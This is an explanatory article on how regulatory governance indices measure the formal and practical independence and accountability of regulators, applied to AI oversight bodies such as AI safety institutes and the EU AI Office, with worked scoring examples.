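# Measuring the independence and accountability of AI oversight bodies with regulatory governance indices

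## Independent regulators and the bodies that oversee AI

Regulatory governance indices score public regulators on how much protection they have from politicians, or on how fully they must answer for their conduct. A researcher draws up a list of questions about an agency, such as how long its head serves, who can dismiss the head and whether the agency must report to parliament, then assigns a number to each possible answer and combines the numbers. Economists devised the early versions for central banks, and political scientists later adapted them to the agencies that regulate electricity, telecoms, finance, medicines and food. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, has its own indices.

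Since 2023, governments have also been creating bodies to examine artificial intelligence. An AI oversight body is a public body that tests, supervises or regulates AI systems or their developers, whether or not it can issue binding orders. These bodies range from teams of scientists inside a ministry to regulators that can penalise companies. The regulatory governance indices predate all of them, and the questions used in the indices do not always suit AI oversight bodies.

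### Why governments give up control

Researchers designed the indices for independent regulatory agencies, which are public bodies with regulatory authority that are not hierarchically subordinate to elected politicians. Such agencies once existed mainly in the United States and in a few sectors such as financial markets. By the time *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) surveyed the research, these agencies had become common across countries and policy areas. Their spread needs explaining because politicians do not usually give power away.

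The best-known explanation for making regulators independent is credibility. Suppose a government opens a state-monopoly electricity market to private firms and promises to treat them fairly if they build power stations. Once the stations are built, the firms cannot undo the investment, and the government may find it convenient to favour the old monopolist or hold prices down before an election. If investors expect this, they will not build, and the government will not get the market it wanted, even if its promise was sincere. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in 1977 that a government that keeps its discretion can do worse, by its own standards, than one that commits to a rule in advance, because people anticipate the later changes and act on them.

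The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued in the 1990s that politicians delegate to regulators "in order to increase the credibility of their policy commitments". Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, explains that elected politicians find it hard to be credible on their own because they focus on the next election and no legislature can bind its successor. An agency with a fixed mandate and no election to fight is less tempted to abandon a commitment. Credibility matters most where the government cannot use force. It can compel a domestic firm to do a good deal, but it has to persuade a foreign investor. A government that expects to lose office may also delegate to put its policy out of its successor's reach. The case for delegation is weaker where many actors, known as veto players, must agree before policy can change, because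 promises are already fairly safe.

Governments face much the same temptation with AI. Relaxing a safety rule for a large AI developer may bring investment or goodwill before the next election, while any harm would come later and perhaps under a different government. But in the electricity case, the government has to convince investors, who can keep their money if they doubt its promises. With AI safety, it mostly has to convince members of the public, who have no comparable way to withhold anything, and the companies may be quite content with a promise that nobody believes. Being unreliable about AI safety therefore hurts a government less and more slowly, so it has less reason of its own to limit its discretion.

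Expertise is the other standard reason for delegation. Regulators of drugs or electricity grids need knowledge that ministers and generalist civil servants lack. AI is an extreme case, because few people can test the most advanced models and companies pay those people very well. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) lists among the successes of the UK's AI Security Institute its recruitment of top technical talent into government on lower salaries than the private sector offers. But the institute is part of a government department, and a ministry can hire experts without giving them any independence. Expertise therefore explains why a specialised body exists, but only the credibility argument, or something like it, explains why politicians should not interfere with it.

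Governments may also be less calculating than either explanation assumes. Gilardi and Maggetti report that a country becomes more likely to create an independent regulator as the number of such regulators in other countries and sectors grows, even after allowing for other causes. In their view, governments at first had to justify creating an independent agency, but later, at least for utilities, they had to justify not creating one. Safety institutes may be spreading in a similar way. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bodies like the British one in ten other countries, often set up with British help. A government that copies an institution because it looks respectable may adopt its name but few of its safeguards.

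The drawback of delegation is that it gives public power to people no voter chose. Gilardi describes the agencies as "not democratically accountable". This is hard to fix, because the promise is believable only if next year's majority cannot easily undo it, and a democrat will object to that same constraint. The objection has some force for AI. Experts in model testing have no special authority to decide how much risk of a cyberattack or an engineered disease a society should run in exchange for faster medical research, because that is not a technical question. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took this view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), saying that decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament, with researchers informing them.

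Independence does not reliably bring the expected benefits. Gilardi and Maggetti call the research on agencies' performance inconclusive, partly because legislators set such vague goals for regulators. They cite Britain's Financial Services Authority as a warning. It had more than 2,500 staff and important powers, and it was independent both formally and in practice. It still took public blame for "light-touch" regulation and for failing to prevent the financial crisis of 2008–2010, after which the government planned to break it up.

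### Independence, accountability and powers

People who call a regulator "strong" or "independent" may mean that it is independent of politicians, independent of the companies it regulates, accountable, or powerful. A regulator can have a lot of one of these qualities and almost none of another. The indices sometimes combine them. Gilardi's index, for example, counts an agency's powers towards its independence.

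Gilardi and Maggetti define independence as an agency's ability to form its own view of what it should do and to act on that view without outside constraint. An agency can have more or less of either ability.

An agency's independence from politicians can be formal or de facto. Formal independence is the protection from political interference written into the legal texts that create and govern the agency, such as a clause that gives its head a six-year term and forbids the minister to cut it short. De facto independence is the degree to which the agency makes its day-to-day decisions without interference. An agency has little of it if the minister telephones before each big decision and the head gives way, even with such a clause in place. In Gilardi and Maggetti's comparison, Sweden's financial regulator had high formal independence that did not translate into practice, while Germany's,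 BaFin, was more independent in practice than its legal texts would suggest. Such gaps arise partly because no statute can specify in advance everything an agency must do, so a good deal depends on habit and on who holds the posts.

In *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, two former officials say that the White House had asked staff of the federal AI testing centre, which is part of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office. If the officials are right, the centre's line of command changed without any change in the legal texts, so an index based on those texts would give the centre the same score before and after.

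Independence from regulated companies is distinct from independence from politicians. Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public, and it can happen even to an agency free from political interference. It can occur through staff moving between the agency and the industry, frequent private contact, or a budget too small to check companies' claims. Gilardi and Maggetti suggest that the two kinds of independence are linked, and that an agency with little independence from politicians should have considerable independence from industry because it cannot serve both. The British institute seems to fit this view poorly, because it sits inside a government department and also relies on developers' goodwill for access to their models.

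Foreign governments can interfere as well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. Indices whose questions cover ministers and, less often, companies have no natural place to record this kind of interference.

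Accountability is an agency's duty to inform others about its conduct and to explain it, with or without sanctions. Agencies can meet this duty through annual reports, hearings before parliamentary committees and published test results. A committee that can only demand reasons for a decision holds the agency to account, whereas a minister who can overturn the decision controls the agency. An agency could therefore be both very independent and very accountable, although an index that subtracts points from independence for every duty to report will make the two seem less compatible than they are.

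An agency's powers, such as investigating, fining or making rules, are distinct from its independence, which is how freely it uses them. A powerful agency may take daily orders from a minister, and a weak one may be free from interference because it can't do anything that others would object to.

### The bodies that oversee AI in December 2026

**Technical institutes inside ministries** are the best-known type. They test advanced models and research the risks. Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of a government department. Its American counterpart is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and originated as the AI Safety Institute (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI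 partnership*, 2026). *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) grouped the British and American institutes with Japan's and found that none of the three had regulatory powers.

**Regulators with binding powers** over the developers of general-purpose models are much rarer. The main example is the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission. Unlike the AI safety institutes, it can request information from developers and apply sanctions, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen countries that host no frontier developer. It found that almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its own findings, and that only the EU imposed a binding evaluation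 duty on model developers.

**Separate statutory agencies** have their own legal existence outside a ministry's ordinary hierarchy, but do not necessarily have strong powers. Spain has one devoted to AI, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA). More often, older institutions such as data protection authorities oversee AI. Four in five of the bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped had mandates that predate general-purpose AI.

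**Private auditors** are not public bodies, so they fall outside the definition of an AI oversight body, but governments have begun to rely on them for similar work. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, under voluntary pledges that set no deadline for finishing the audits. The companies will also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

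An auditor of this kind may be quite independent of ministers, but it is less independent of the company it audits, because that company hires it. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select.

### Why a score would be useful

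The simplest use of these indices is to compare oversight bodies. The AI Office and the British institute both sit inside an executive, so neither is an independent regulatory agency in the strict sense, but the AI Office can penalise a developer, while the British institute can only request cooperation. Ordinary descriptions tend to miss such differences. The Associated Press story calls CAISI an independent division of the Commerce Department, which is hard to reconcile with its place inside one of that department's agencies. A scorer has to specify in what respect a body is independent and cite the relevant clause.

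The many proposals for new bodies need the same treatment. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, summarises its demand as a new oversight body with teeth that would regulate the entire AI supply chain. Two months later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of statutory powers to see models and to restrict or halt their deployment. Giving a body teeth means giving it powers, which leaves open who would appoint its head, where its money would come from, and to whom it would have to explain a decision to stop a product. An index is in large part a checklist of those questions, and legislators can use it while a bill is still in draft, when changes are easier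 to make.

Lastly, the indices can be used to warn that an oversight body is becoming unaccountable. A body with the authority to inspect unreleased models and block them would handle trade secrets and security-sensitive findings, so it would have good reasons to keep much of its work secret. Its power could go unchecked even while it did exactly what its founders asked. Existing American arrangements are too weak to pose that danger, but they are already secretive. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. ABC News reported that by November CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on AI systems no longer appeared. A score for independence from politicians would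 not reflect this secrecy. It belongs under accountability, which is a good reason to score accountability separately and to repeat the scoring whenever a body's powers grow.

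## Scoring independence from an agency's founding law

Researchers score an agency's formal independence by reading the law that created it and looking for ways it lets politicians put pressure on the agency. A minister can easily apply pressure if the law allows them to dismiss the agency's head at will or decide whether to renew the head's contract. A minister with neither power has to influence the agency less directly or accept its decisions.

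In 1992 the economists Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published an index of this kind for central banks, with sixteen questions about a bank's governor, its influence over policy, its objectives and the limits on its lending to the government. They chose the weights that seemed most plausible to them. Half of the questions were about lending, which has no counterpart at a regulator of medicines or telephones. Gilardi therefore kept the method but changed much of the content when building a general index for regulators in 2002.

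### Gilardi's index

Gilardi's index has 21 questions, called items, grouped into five dimensions. Six items concern the agency's head: the length of the term, who makes the appointment, the grounds for dismissal, whether the head may hold another government post, whether the appointment is renewable, and whether the law requires the head to be independent. Six more cover the same points for members of the management board. Four items concern the agency's relationship with the government and parliament, and four concern its finances and internal organisation. The last dimension has one item, on who has the authority to regulate the sector. Each possible answer has a score from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent).

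| Dimension | Items | Weight of each item in the total | An example item and its codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency head | 6 | 0.033 | Length of term: 1.00 for more than eight years, 0.80 for six to eight, 0.60 for five, 0.40 for four, 0.20 for a shorter term or one that the appointer sets at will, 0.00 if the term is not fixed |
| Board members | 6 | 0.033 | Dismissal: 1.00 if impossible, 0.67 if allowed only for reasons unrelated to policy, 0.33 if the law has no clause on it, 0.00 if the appointer can dismiss at will |
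| Relationship with government and parliament | 4 | 0.05 | Who can overturn decisions, apart from a court: 1.00 if nobody can, 0.67 for a specialised body, 0.33 for the government within limits, 0.00 for the government without limits |
| Financial and organisational autonomy | 4 | 0.05 | Who runs personnel policy: 1.00 for the agency, 0.50 if it shares the task with the government, 0.00 for the government alone |
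| Regulatory competence | 1 | 0.20 | Who regulates the sector: 1.00 for the agency alone, 0.75 if it shares the task with another independent authority, 0.50 if with parliament, 0.25 if with the government, 0.00 if it only gives advice |

The scorer averages the items within each dimension and then averages the five results:

independence = (head + board + relationships + autonomy + competence) ÷ 5

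Suppose a minister appoints the head of a hypothetical regulator for six years (0.00 for the appointer, 0.80 for the term), can renew the appointment once (0.50) and can dismiss the head only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.67). The head may not hold another government post (1.00), but the law does not explicitly require the head to be independent (0.00). These codes average 0.495. If the board members serve on the same conditions, the score for the second dimension is also 0.495.

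The agency scores 0.835 on the third dimension because the law states that it is independent, only a court can overturn its decisions, and it sends annual reports to the government and parliament for information only. It chooses its own staff and structure, fees and public money fund it, and the audit office checks its budget, for an average of 0.79. It shares its authority with the government, which scores 0.25. The overall score is 0.57.

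Gilardi scored the independence of 33 regulators of electricity, telecoms, financial markets, food safety and medicines in seven West European countries. Britain's telecoms regulator, Oftel, got 0.74, while Belgium's got 0.36. Scores varied within Belgium too, where the electricity regulator tied with Italy's for the highest score, 0.75. Ministries that regulated directly scored 0.00, and the next lowest score was the German medicines institute's 0.21.

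*The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005) extended the scoring to 106 regulators in seventeen countries and seven sectors. The average score was 0.41, and the highest was 0.83. Of the 106 regulators, 23 were ministries with a score of zero, so the separate agencies alone averaged about 0.52. Regulators of telecoms and electricity were on average about twice as independent as regulators of medicines, food and the environment, which fits the view that governments delegate most when they need to reassure investors.

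Although the index concerns the law, Gilardi usually relied on questionnaires filled in by agency officials instead of legal texts, because the statutes were hard to find and many were in languages Gilardi could not read. Gilardi argued that the questions were factual, since the answers were in the statutes. Even so, an official can misremember a clause, or describe what usually happens instead of what the law requires.

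### What equal weights amount to

Each dimension counts for one fifth of the total, however many items it contains. The single item on competence therefore has a weight of 0.20, six times that of any item on the agency's head. Giving the invented regulator sole competence would raise its score from 0.57 to 0.72, close to Oftel's. Allowing the minister to dismiss the head and every board member at will would lower it only to 0.53. These sizes look wrong to anyone worried about political interference, because letting the minister remove the agency's whole leadership changes the score less than a change to its remit does.

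Gilardi thought that "combining variables is unavoidably arbitrary" and weighted the dimensions equally because that was the simplest option, though one could reasonably hold that the status of the agency head matters more than the other dimensions. Gilardi also tried a version of the index with different weights, and the statistical results were much the same. Those results concerned broad patterns across 33 cases, such as whether economic regulators are more independent than social ones, which can hold even when the weights change considerably. The score of a single agency is much more sensitive to the choice of weights.

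Equal weighting is also not fully neutral, because its effect depends on how the items are grouped. If all 21 items had the same weight, each would count for 0.048 of the total. Sole competence would then add less than 0.04 to the invented regulator's score, compared with 0.15 under Gilardi's grouping. Both methods are forms of equal weighting, and the concept of independence doesn't determine which is right.

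Gilardi also argued that, because independence is a contested concept, no index of it will satisfy everyone, and an index should be judged by how well it fits its designer's definition. He chose to measure independence as set out in statutes. This answers the complaint that his scores ignore informal pressure, but it is a weaker defence of items that do not seem to measure even formal independence.

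### Five objections

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, list weaknesses in Gilardi's index and several similar indices. Their most basic criticism is that the designers confused independence with powers. Gilardi gave points for exclusive competence. Other researchers gave them to telecoms regulators for the power to intervene in disputes over connecting companies' networks, or to EU agencies for the power to make binding decisions. Under that last rule, the European Union's AI Office would earn points for its power to penalise developers, even if a commissioner dictated every penalty.

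Counting an agency's powers as part of its independence distorts research as well as individual scores. If countries with high-scoring telecoms regulators have lower connection charges, but the score includes the power to intervene on charges, researchers cannot tell from the score whether the lower charges result from the regulator's independence from politicians or its power over companies. They also cannot use the index to study whether legislators give more independence to agencies with fewer powers, because it combines the two in one score.

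Hanretty and Koop also object to how index designers treat gaps in the law. Statutes often have no clause on dismissal, reappointment or holding other posts. Most designers treat such a gap as weak protection, but legislators may have left a rule out because they thought it too obvious to write down. For example, the law may well not ban a serving minister from heading a regulator in a country where nobody would consider appointing one. Designers were also inconsistent, since Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti treated a missing dismissal clause as if it prohibited dismissal.

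Hanretty and Koop say that Gilardi treated a missing dismissal clause as permission to dismiss, which is not quite accurate. Gilardi's table gives a missing clause 0.33 and an explicit power to dismiss at will 0.00. Their objection does hold for the item on holding other government posts, where a law with no clause gets the same 0.00 as a law that allows it.

The ranking of the answers can also be doubtful. A longer term clearly gives more protection than a shorter one. But Gilardi scored appointment by parliament 0.50 and appointment by one or two ministers 0.00, and it is hard to see why being chosen by a different group of politicians should make a board more independent of politicians. A cabinet with a parliamentary majority may control both kinds of appointment. If each party in parliament fills some of the seats, the board may be more partisan than one chosen by a minister.

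In the two remaining objections, Hanretty and Koop call the weights of the items arbitrary and doubt that the answers to each item are evenly spaced. For example, Gilardi gave 1.00 for a non-renewable appointment, 0.50 for one renewable once and 0.00 for one renewable repeatedly. But most of the harm to independence comes from the first renewal. A head who wants a second term has a reason to please the minister, whereas one who has served two terms may be looking forward to retirement and may not care much about a third.

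### Independence as a latent trait

Hanretty and Koop estimated the weights statistically instead of choosing better ones by judgement. They used a latent trait model, which infers an unobserved quality from the pattern of answers to many items. Examiners use such models to estimate pupils' mathematical ability from the questions they got right, and to work out which questions are hard and which do not separate strong pupils from weak ones. Hanretty and Koop treated the agencies as the pupils and the items in Gilardi's index as the exam questions.

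Hanretty and Koop's version is known as the graded response model. For agency i and item j it has the form

y(i, j) = α(j) + β(j) × θ(i) + ε(i, j)

The term θ(i) is the agency's formal independence, which is what the researchers want to know. The discrimination parameter β(j) is the strength of the link between the item and independence. The constant α(j) shifts the answers to that item up or down for all agencies, and ε(i, j) is random error with a normal distribution. Nobody observes y(i, j), which is a continuous quantity, whereas a statute can only fall into one of a few categories. Each item therefore has a series of cut-off points γ, and the agency falls into category c of the item when

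γ(j, c − 1) < y(i, j) ≤ γ(j, c)

An agency with a larger θ is likely to clear more cut-offs on any item with a positive β. The cut-offs don't have to be evenly spaced, so the estimated step from a five-year to a six-year term can be bigger or smaller than the step from four to five.

The value of β determines how informative an item is about independence. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of one, and an agency with θ = 1 has an even chance of giving the higher answer to a yes-or-no item. If β is 2, an agency with θ = 1.5 has an 84% chance of giving the higher answer, so the answer is quite informative. If β is 0.1, the same agency's chance is 52%, and the answer is close to worthless as evidence of independence. A negative β means more independent agencies tend to give what the designer thought was the less independent answer.

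A latent trait score has no natural zero or maximum. It places an agency relative to the others in the sample, and researchers need the whole sample to calculate it. Anyone can calculate a Gilardi score by hand from a single agency's statute, which is a large part of the score's appeal when oversight bodies are new and few.

Hanretty and Koop identified 502 regulators in seven sectors from the membership lists of international associations. They sent them an online survey based on Gilardi's items and got data on 175 agencies. They left the word "independence" out of the survey so that officials would not be tempted to make their agency look good, and asked separately whether the law had any provision on each item.

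Hanretty and Koop also read the statutes of the twenty European competition authorities that had replied, and compared their own coding with the officials' answers. Agreement was good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79, where 1 is perfect. Agencies in richer countries were more likely to reply, and they warn that their results may not apply to developing countries.

### The four items that failed

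Four items had discrimination parameters that were negative or close to zero: the appointment of the head, the appointment of the board, exclusive competence, and the duty to report to parliament. Hanretty and Koop dropped them and re-estimated the model.

Exclusive competence had a parameter close to zero. Knowing that an agency has sole authority over its sector does not help predict whether its head has a secure term or whether a minister can overturn its decisions. This supports the argument that powers and independence are separate. It is also a problem for Gilardi's index, in which the item makes up a fifth of the score.

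The appointment items had negative parameters. Agencies whose heads and boards are appointed by the executive tended to have more of the other legal protections. Hanretty and Koop conclude that Gilardi's order of answers was wrong and that researchers should leave the method of appointment out of such indices, even though every index they knew of included it. They allow that it might still affect independence in practice. One possible explanation for the negative parameters is that ministers are more willing to grant long and secure terms when they will choose the appointees.

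Gilardi also subtracted points for duties to report to parliament, but agencies with heavier reporting duties tended to be better protected from politicians. This finding is relevant to whether accountability and independence conflict.

An item fails in this model when it does not vary with the other items. Such failures are evidence about how legislators combine provisions when they draft a law, but not direct evidence about what keeps politicians out of an agency's decisions. A president who can put a friend in charge of an agency gains some influence over it, whatever the statistical relationship between appointment rules and term lengths. Hanretty and Koop accept that theory could justify keeping an item that performs badly, but say that prior knowledge about independence is too weak to support such choices. The case for dropping exclusive competence is strong because theory and data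 both support it, while the case for dropping appointments is weaker.

The model has a separate cut-off for having any provision at all, so it can be used to estimate how independent agencies without one tend to be. The older indices treated these agencies as the least independent. This tended to be true when the missing provision concerned the length of terms or whether the head may hold other posts, but not when it concerned dismissal or other posts held by board members. A law with no dismissal clause was compatible with more independence than a law with an explicit but weak one.

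A clause such as "the minister may remove the director at any time" reflects a legislator's choice, but a law without one may leave removal to general administrative law or custom. Hanretty and Koop recommend treating a gap as missing data. A scorer with only one statute would then leave the item out of the average or look for the rule elsewhere in the country's law, and report having done so.

The surviving items on the head and the board carried more weight than in Gilardi's index, and those on the running of the organisation carried less. If a researcher could ask only one question about an agency, Hanretty and Koop would suggest asking how long board members' terms last.

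The cut-offs also show which concessions politicians make easily. Letting an audit office check the budget is a small concession, perhaps because auditors work for politicians too. Limiting reappointment is also fairly easy, and is a better sign of independence. Terms of more than six years, and full control over the agency's own internal organisation, are typical only of the most independent agencies.

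### What difference the new measure made

One way to judge a measure of formal independence is to see how well it matches independence in practice. The political scientist Martino Maggetti had scored sixteen West European regulators on their actual independence from politicians. Gilardi's index has a correlation of 0.23 with those scores. Hanretty and Koop's measure has a correlation of 0.34, which they describe as a very slight improvement. Neither correlation is statistically significant, because with sixteen cases it would have to reach about 0.50 to pass the usual test. Even at face value, Hanretty and Koop's measure accounts for only about 12% of the variation in practical independence.

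A second check used Gilardi's own data on 106 regulators. Gilardi had found that agencies were more independent in countries where governments ran a higher risk of losing office to opponents with different views, but that independence fell again where the risk was very high. The explanation was that a party expecting to return to power soon would mostly be limiting its own future control by making agencies independent. When Hanretty and Koop applied their model to the same data, independence rose with the risk, even where it was highest.

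Gilardi's other findings still held. Regulators of utilities and financial markets were more independent than social regulators, and agencies were less independent in countries with many veto players. The large differences Gilardi found therefore do not depend much on the scoring method, but smaller ones may.

### Which way the funding item runs

Gilardi gave 1.00 to an agency funded by fees from the industry it regulates and 0.00 to one funded by the government. This makes sense for measuring independence from politicians, because a government that funds an agency can threaten to withdraw the money. An index of independence from industry should reverse the scores.

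*Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, a later work by the critics themselves, Koop and Hanretty, reverses the order. It applies a latent trait model based on Gilardi's items to competition authorities in thirty OECD countries. Its table of items lists the answers from least to most independent. For the budget, "only fees/levies from the industry" comes first and "only or primarily government funding" comes last, with a discrimination parameter of 0.7. Read literally, this ordering makes government funding a sign of independence from politicians.

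The result is more likely a misprint than a real finding. The table also lists cut-offs of 2.0 for mixed funding and 3.3 for government funding. With those cut-offs, the formula in the text gives a competition authority of average independence at least an 80% chance of being funded entirely by industry fees. That is hard to believe, since well-known authorities such as Germany's Federal Cartel Office and Sweden's competition authority are funded from the state budget.

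The figures make sense if the table's labels are in reverse order. Most authorities would then be funded by the government, a few would have mixed funding, and even fewer would rely on fees. Those relying on fees would tend to be more independent, as Gilardi assumed. The table also reverses Gilardi's order for budget control, internal organisation and personnel policy, but this makes no difference because the first two have parameters of 0.0 and the third has no estimate.

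The printed table is therefore poor evidence that Gilardi scored the funding item in the wrong direction, but it shows how easily a scorer who copies a coding scheme can reverse an item. The direction is worth stating in words every time, along with the group the agency is supposed to be independent from. An AI oversight body funded by fees from a few large developers would get full marks on Gilardi's item, though many people would consider it compromised.

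Koop and Hanretty's results, based on 46 cases, also show that latent trait models have their own problems when the sample is small. One item, on whether the founding documents mention the dismissal of the head, has a discrimination parameter of 225.5, while the other estimates lie between 0.0 and 1.3. An estimate that large usually means the answer happens to split a small sample almost perfectly. A model fitted only to the dozen or so AI safety institutes would be even less stable.

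Gilardi put ministries on the same scale as agencies, at zero. Koop and Hanretty instead left out ministerial competition authorities, reasoning that a body with no independence is different from an independent agency with the lowest possible score. Under Gilardi's convention, every AI safety institute inside a ministry gets a zero, whatever its law or charter provides. If the scorer codes the items one by one, the institutes' scores will differ, but they will not be comparable with Gilardi's zeros.

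### Scores that move when laws change

A formal score needs a date because legislators amend the laws that govern agencies. Koop and Hanretty treated an authority as a new case whenever its independence or accountability changed between 2004 and 2014. The score of Greece's competition commission rose from 0.08 to 1.25 in 2012, on a scale where most authorities lie between −1.5 and 1.7. The score of Poland's fell from −1.56 to −3.52 in 2007, the lowest of all. When Britain replaced its Office of Fair Trading with the Competition and Markets Authority in 2014, the score stayed at −0.39, so a new agency can have no more legal protection than the one it replaces.

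A higher score may leave out limits on independence that remain in practice, as Portugal shows. Its competition authority's score rose from 0.91 to 1.73 in 2014, among the highest in the sample, a year after the country adopted a framework law for its regulators. *O Estado Regulador em Portugal* (Lourenço, Ferro and colleagues, 2022) concluded that the Portuguese regulatory state had changed little, and not always for the better. The framework law introduced rules that made decisions more impartial, but it kept restrictions on the regulators' independence, and the possibility of political interference still weakened that independence in practice.

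These findings are compatible with the rise in the score. An index records whether a law contains particular clauses, and those clauses can improve while ministers keep other means of influence, some of which may be in the same law.

### Two kinds of insulation in the United States

All the measures so far reduce independence to a single number. Selin (2013), in *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, argued that this hides the difference between two kinds of legal protection. A law can restrict whom politicians put in charge of an agency and when they can remove them, and it can restrict politicians' opportunities to review the agency's decisions. An agency may have a lot of one kind of protection and very little of the other.

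Selin recorded 50 structural features for 321 American federal bodies (107 agencies and 214 bureaus inside them). She took the data from the United States Code as it stood in 2013, not from the laws that first created the agencies, which can be badly out of date. Congress had amended the Department of Commerce's statute, for example, at least 61 times since 1903.

Selin then fitted a latent trait model with two traits to 27 of the features, assigning each feature to one trait in advance. The first trait, independence of decision makers, includes long and staggered terms, protection from dismissal without good cause, and rules on a board's party balance. The second, independence of policy decisions, includes freedom from review by the White House budget office, the right to go to court without the Justice Department, and funding that does not depend on Congress's annual votes. Agencies' scores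 on each trait have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Body | Independence of decision makers | Independence of policy decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | 1.87 | 3.82 |
| Federal Trade Commission | 0.85 | 2.34 |
| Federal Aviation Administration | −0.79 | 2.08 |
| NASA | 1.82 | −0.12 |
| Office of National Drug Control Policy | 0.28 | −0.73 |

NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration are close to opposites on the two traits, but averaging the traits would make the agencies look similar. The president can dismiss the head of the aviation agency for any reason, but the agency's budget and legislative proposals bypass review by the budget office. The law restricts who can hold senior posts at NASA, but the secretary of defence can review everything the agency does. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent body of America's AI testing centre,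 is near the average on both traits.

Some individual scores are hard to accept. Selin notes that members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission are protected from dismissal, but the commission scores −0.40 for the independence of its decision makers, below the Department of Agriculture at 0.31. This is probably because the commission is counted as a bureau inside a cabinet department, which lowers its score. Some features also have unexpected signs. In Selin's model, requiring outside approval for a policy is associated with more independence, perhaps, as Selin suggests, because Congress wants more information about agencies that it cannot otherwise control. Hanretty and Koop's result on reporting to parliament follows the same pattern. In both cases, the signs reflect how legislators combine provisions rather than the effect of each provision.

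Selin then tested the scores against a 2007 and 2008 survey that asked nearly 2,400 federal executives how much influence the White House and the parties in Congress had over policy decisions in their agency, on a scale from 0 to 4. Across the 86 agencies in both datasets, executives reported less influence where policy decisions scored as more independent. Estimated White House influence fell from 3.7 for an agency built like the drug policy office to 2.5 for one built like the Federal Reserve. The independence of decision makers made no detectable difference to reported influence.

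This result raises a problem for the other indices. Twelve of Gilardi's 21 items concern the terms on which people hold office, and Hanretty and Koop's model gives such items even more weight. These items may fit together best statistically but not be the ones that reduce interference. However, the survey measured perceived influence, and Selin points out that a president who has installed loyal people may not need to interfere. Executives at an agency that was doing exactly what the White House wanted would then report little pressure from it. A scorer is safer reporting the two kinds of protection separately than relying on one of them.

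In the United States, similar clauses against dismissal can offer real protection at one agency and none at another. For decades the Federal Trade Commission was the standard example of an independent agency, because in 1935 the Supreme Court ruled in *Humphrey's Executor* that President Roosevelt could not dismiss a commissioner over policy. On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three and held that the commissioners' protection from dismissal without cause violates the Constitution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The outcome was different for the Federal Reserve, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

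Statutory text stays on the books after a court invalidates it, so a scorer who relied on the text alone would still credit the Federal Trade Commission with a protection it has lost. Invalidated clauses can also still affect how agencies behave. Selin found that hundreds of clauses letting Congress veto agencies' actions remained in the Code after the Supreme Court had ruled against such vetoes, and that agencies generally kept obeying them to avoid conflict with congressional committees. If Congress created an AI regulator and used the commission's wording to protect its head from dismissal, the text would score 0.67 on Gilardi's dismissal item, but a scorer would have to read the case law to find out whether the head had any protection.

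## Measuring how independent regulators are in practice

The most widely used measures of de facto independence rely on the dates when agency heads take office and leave, because governments announce these changes. Pressure from ministers is harder to observe. Statutes and court rulings do not show whether ministers leave a regulator alone. Ministers seldom apply pressure in writing, and researchers cannot track phone calls or hints about next year's budget across dozens of agencies.

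### Turnover rate and political vulnerability

Economists studying central banks developed two such measures. An agency's turnover rate (TOR) is one divided by the average tenure of its heads in years. Its political vulnerability (VUL) is the share of changes of government that are followed by a new agency head within six months. High values suggest politicians treat the post as theirs to fill.

Suppose a regulator has had six heads in 24 years. Their average tenure is four years, so TOR is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. The government changed five times in the same period, and twice a new head took over within six months, so VUL is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40.

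Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, calculated both measures for 87 regulators in seventeen West European countries, from the careers of 321 chief executives. They put TOR and VUL on a common scale, averaged them and subtracted the result from one, so that a higher score means more independence. With the averages and standard deviations in their sample, the formula is

independence in practice = 1 − ½ × [(TOR − 0.19) ÷ 0.12 + (VUL − 0.09) ÷ 0.14]

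The invented regulator scores −0.36. The sample average is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.82 and a range from −2.03 to 1.88, so this regulator looks heavily politicised. But if one of the two new heads had arrived a few weeks later, in the seventh month instead of the fifth, VUL would be 0.20 and the score would be 0.36, almost a standard deviation higher.

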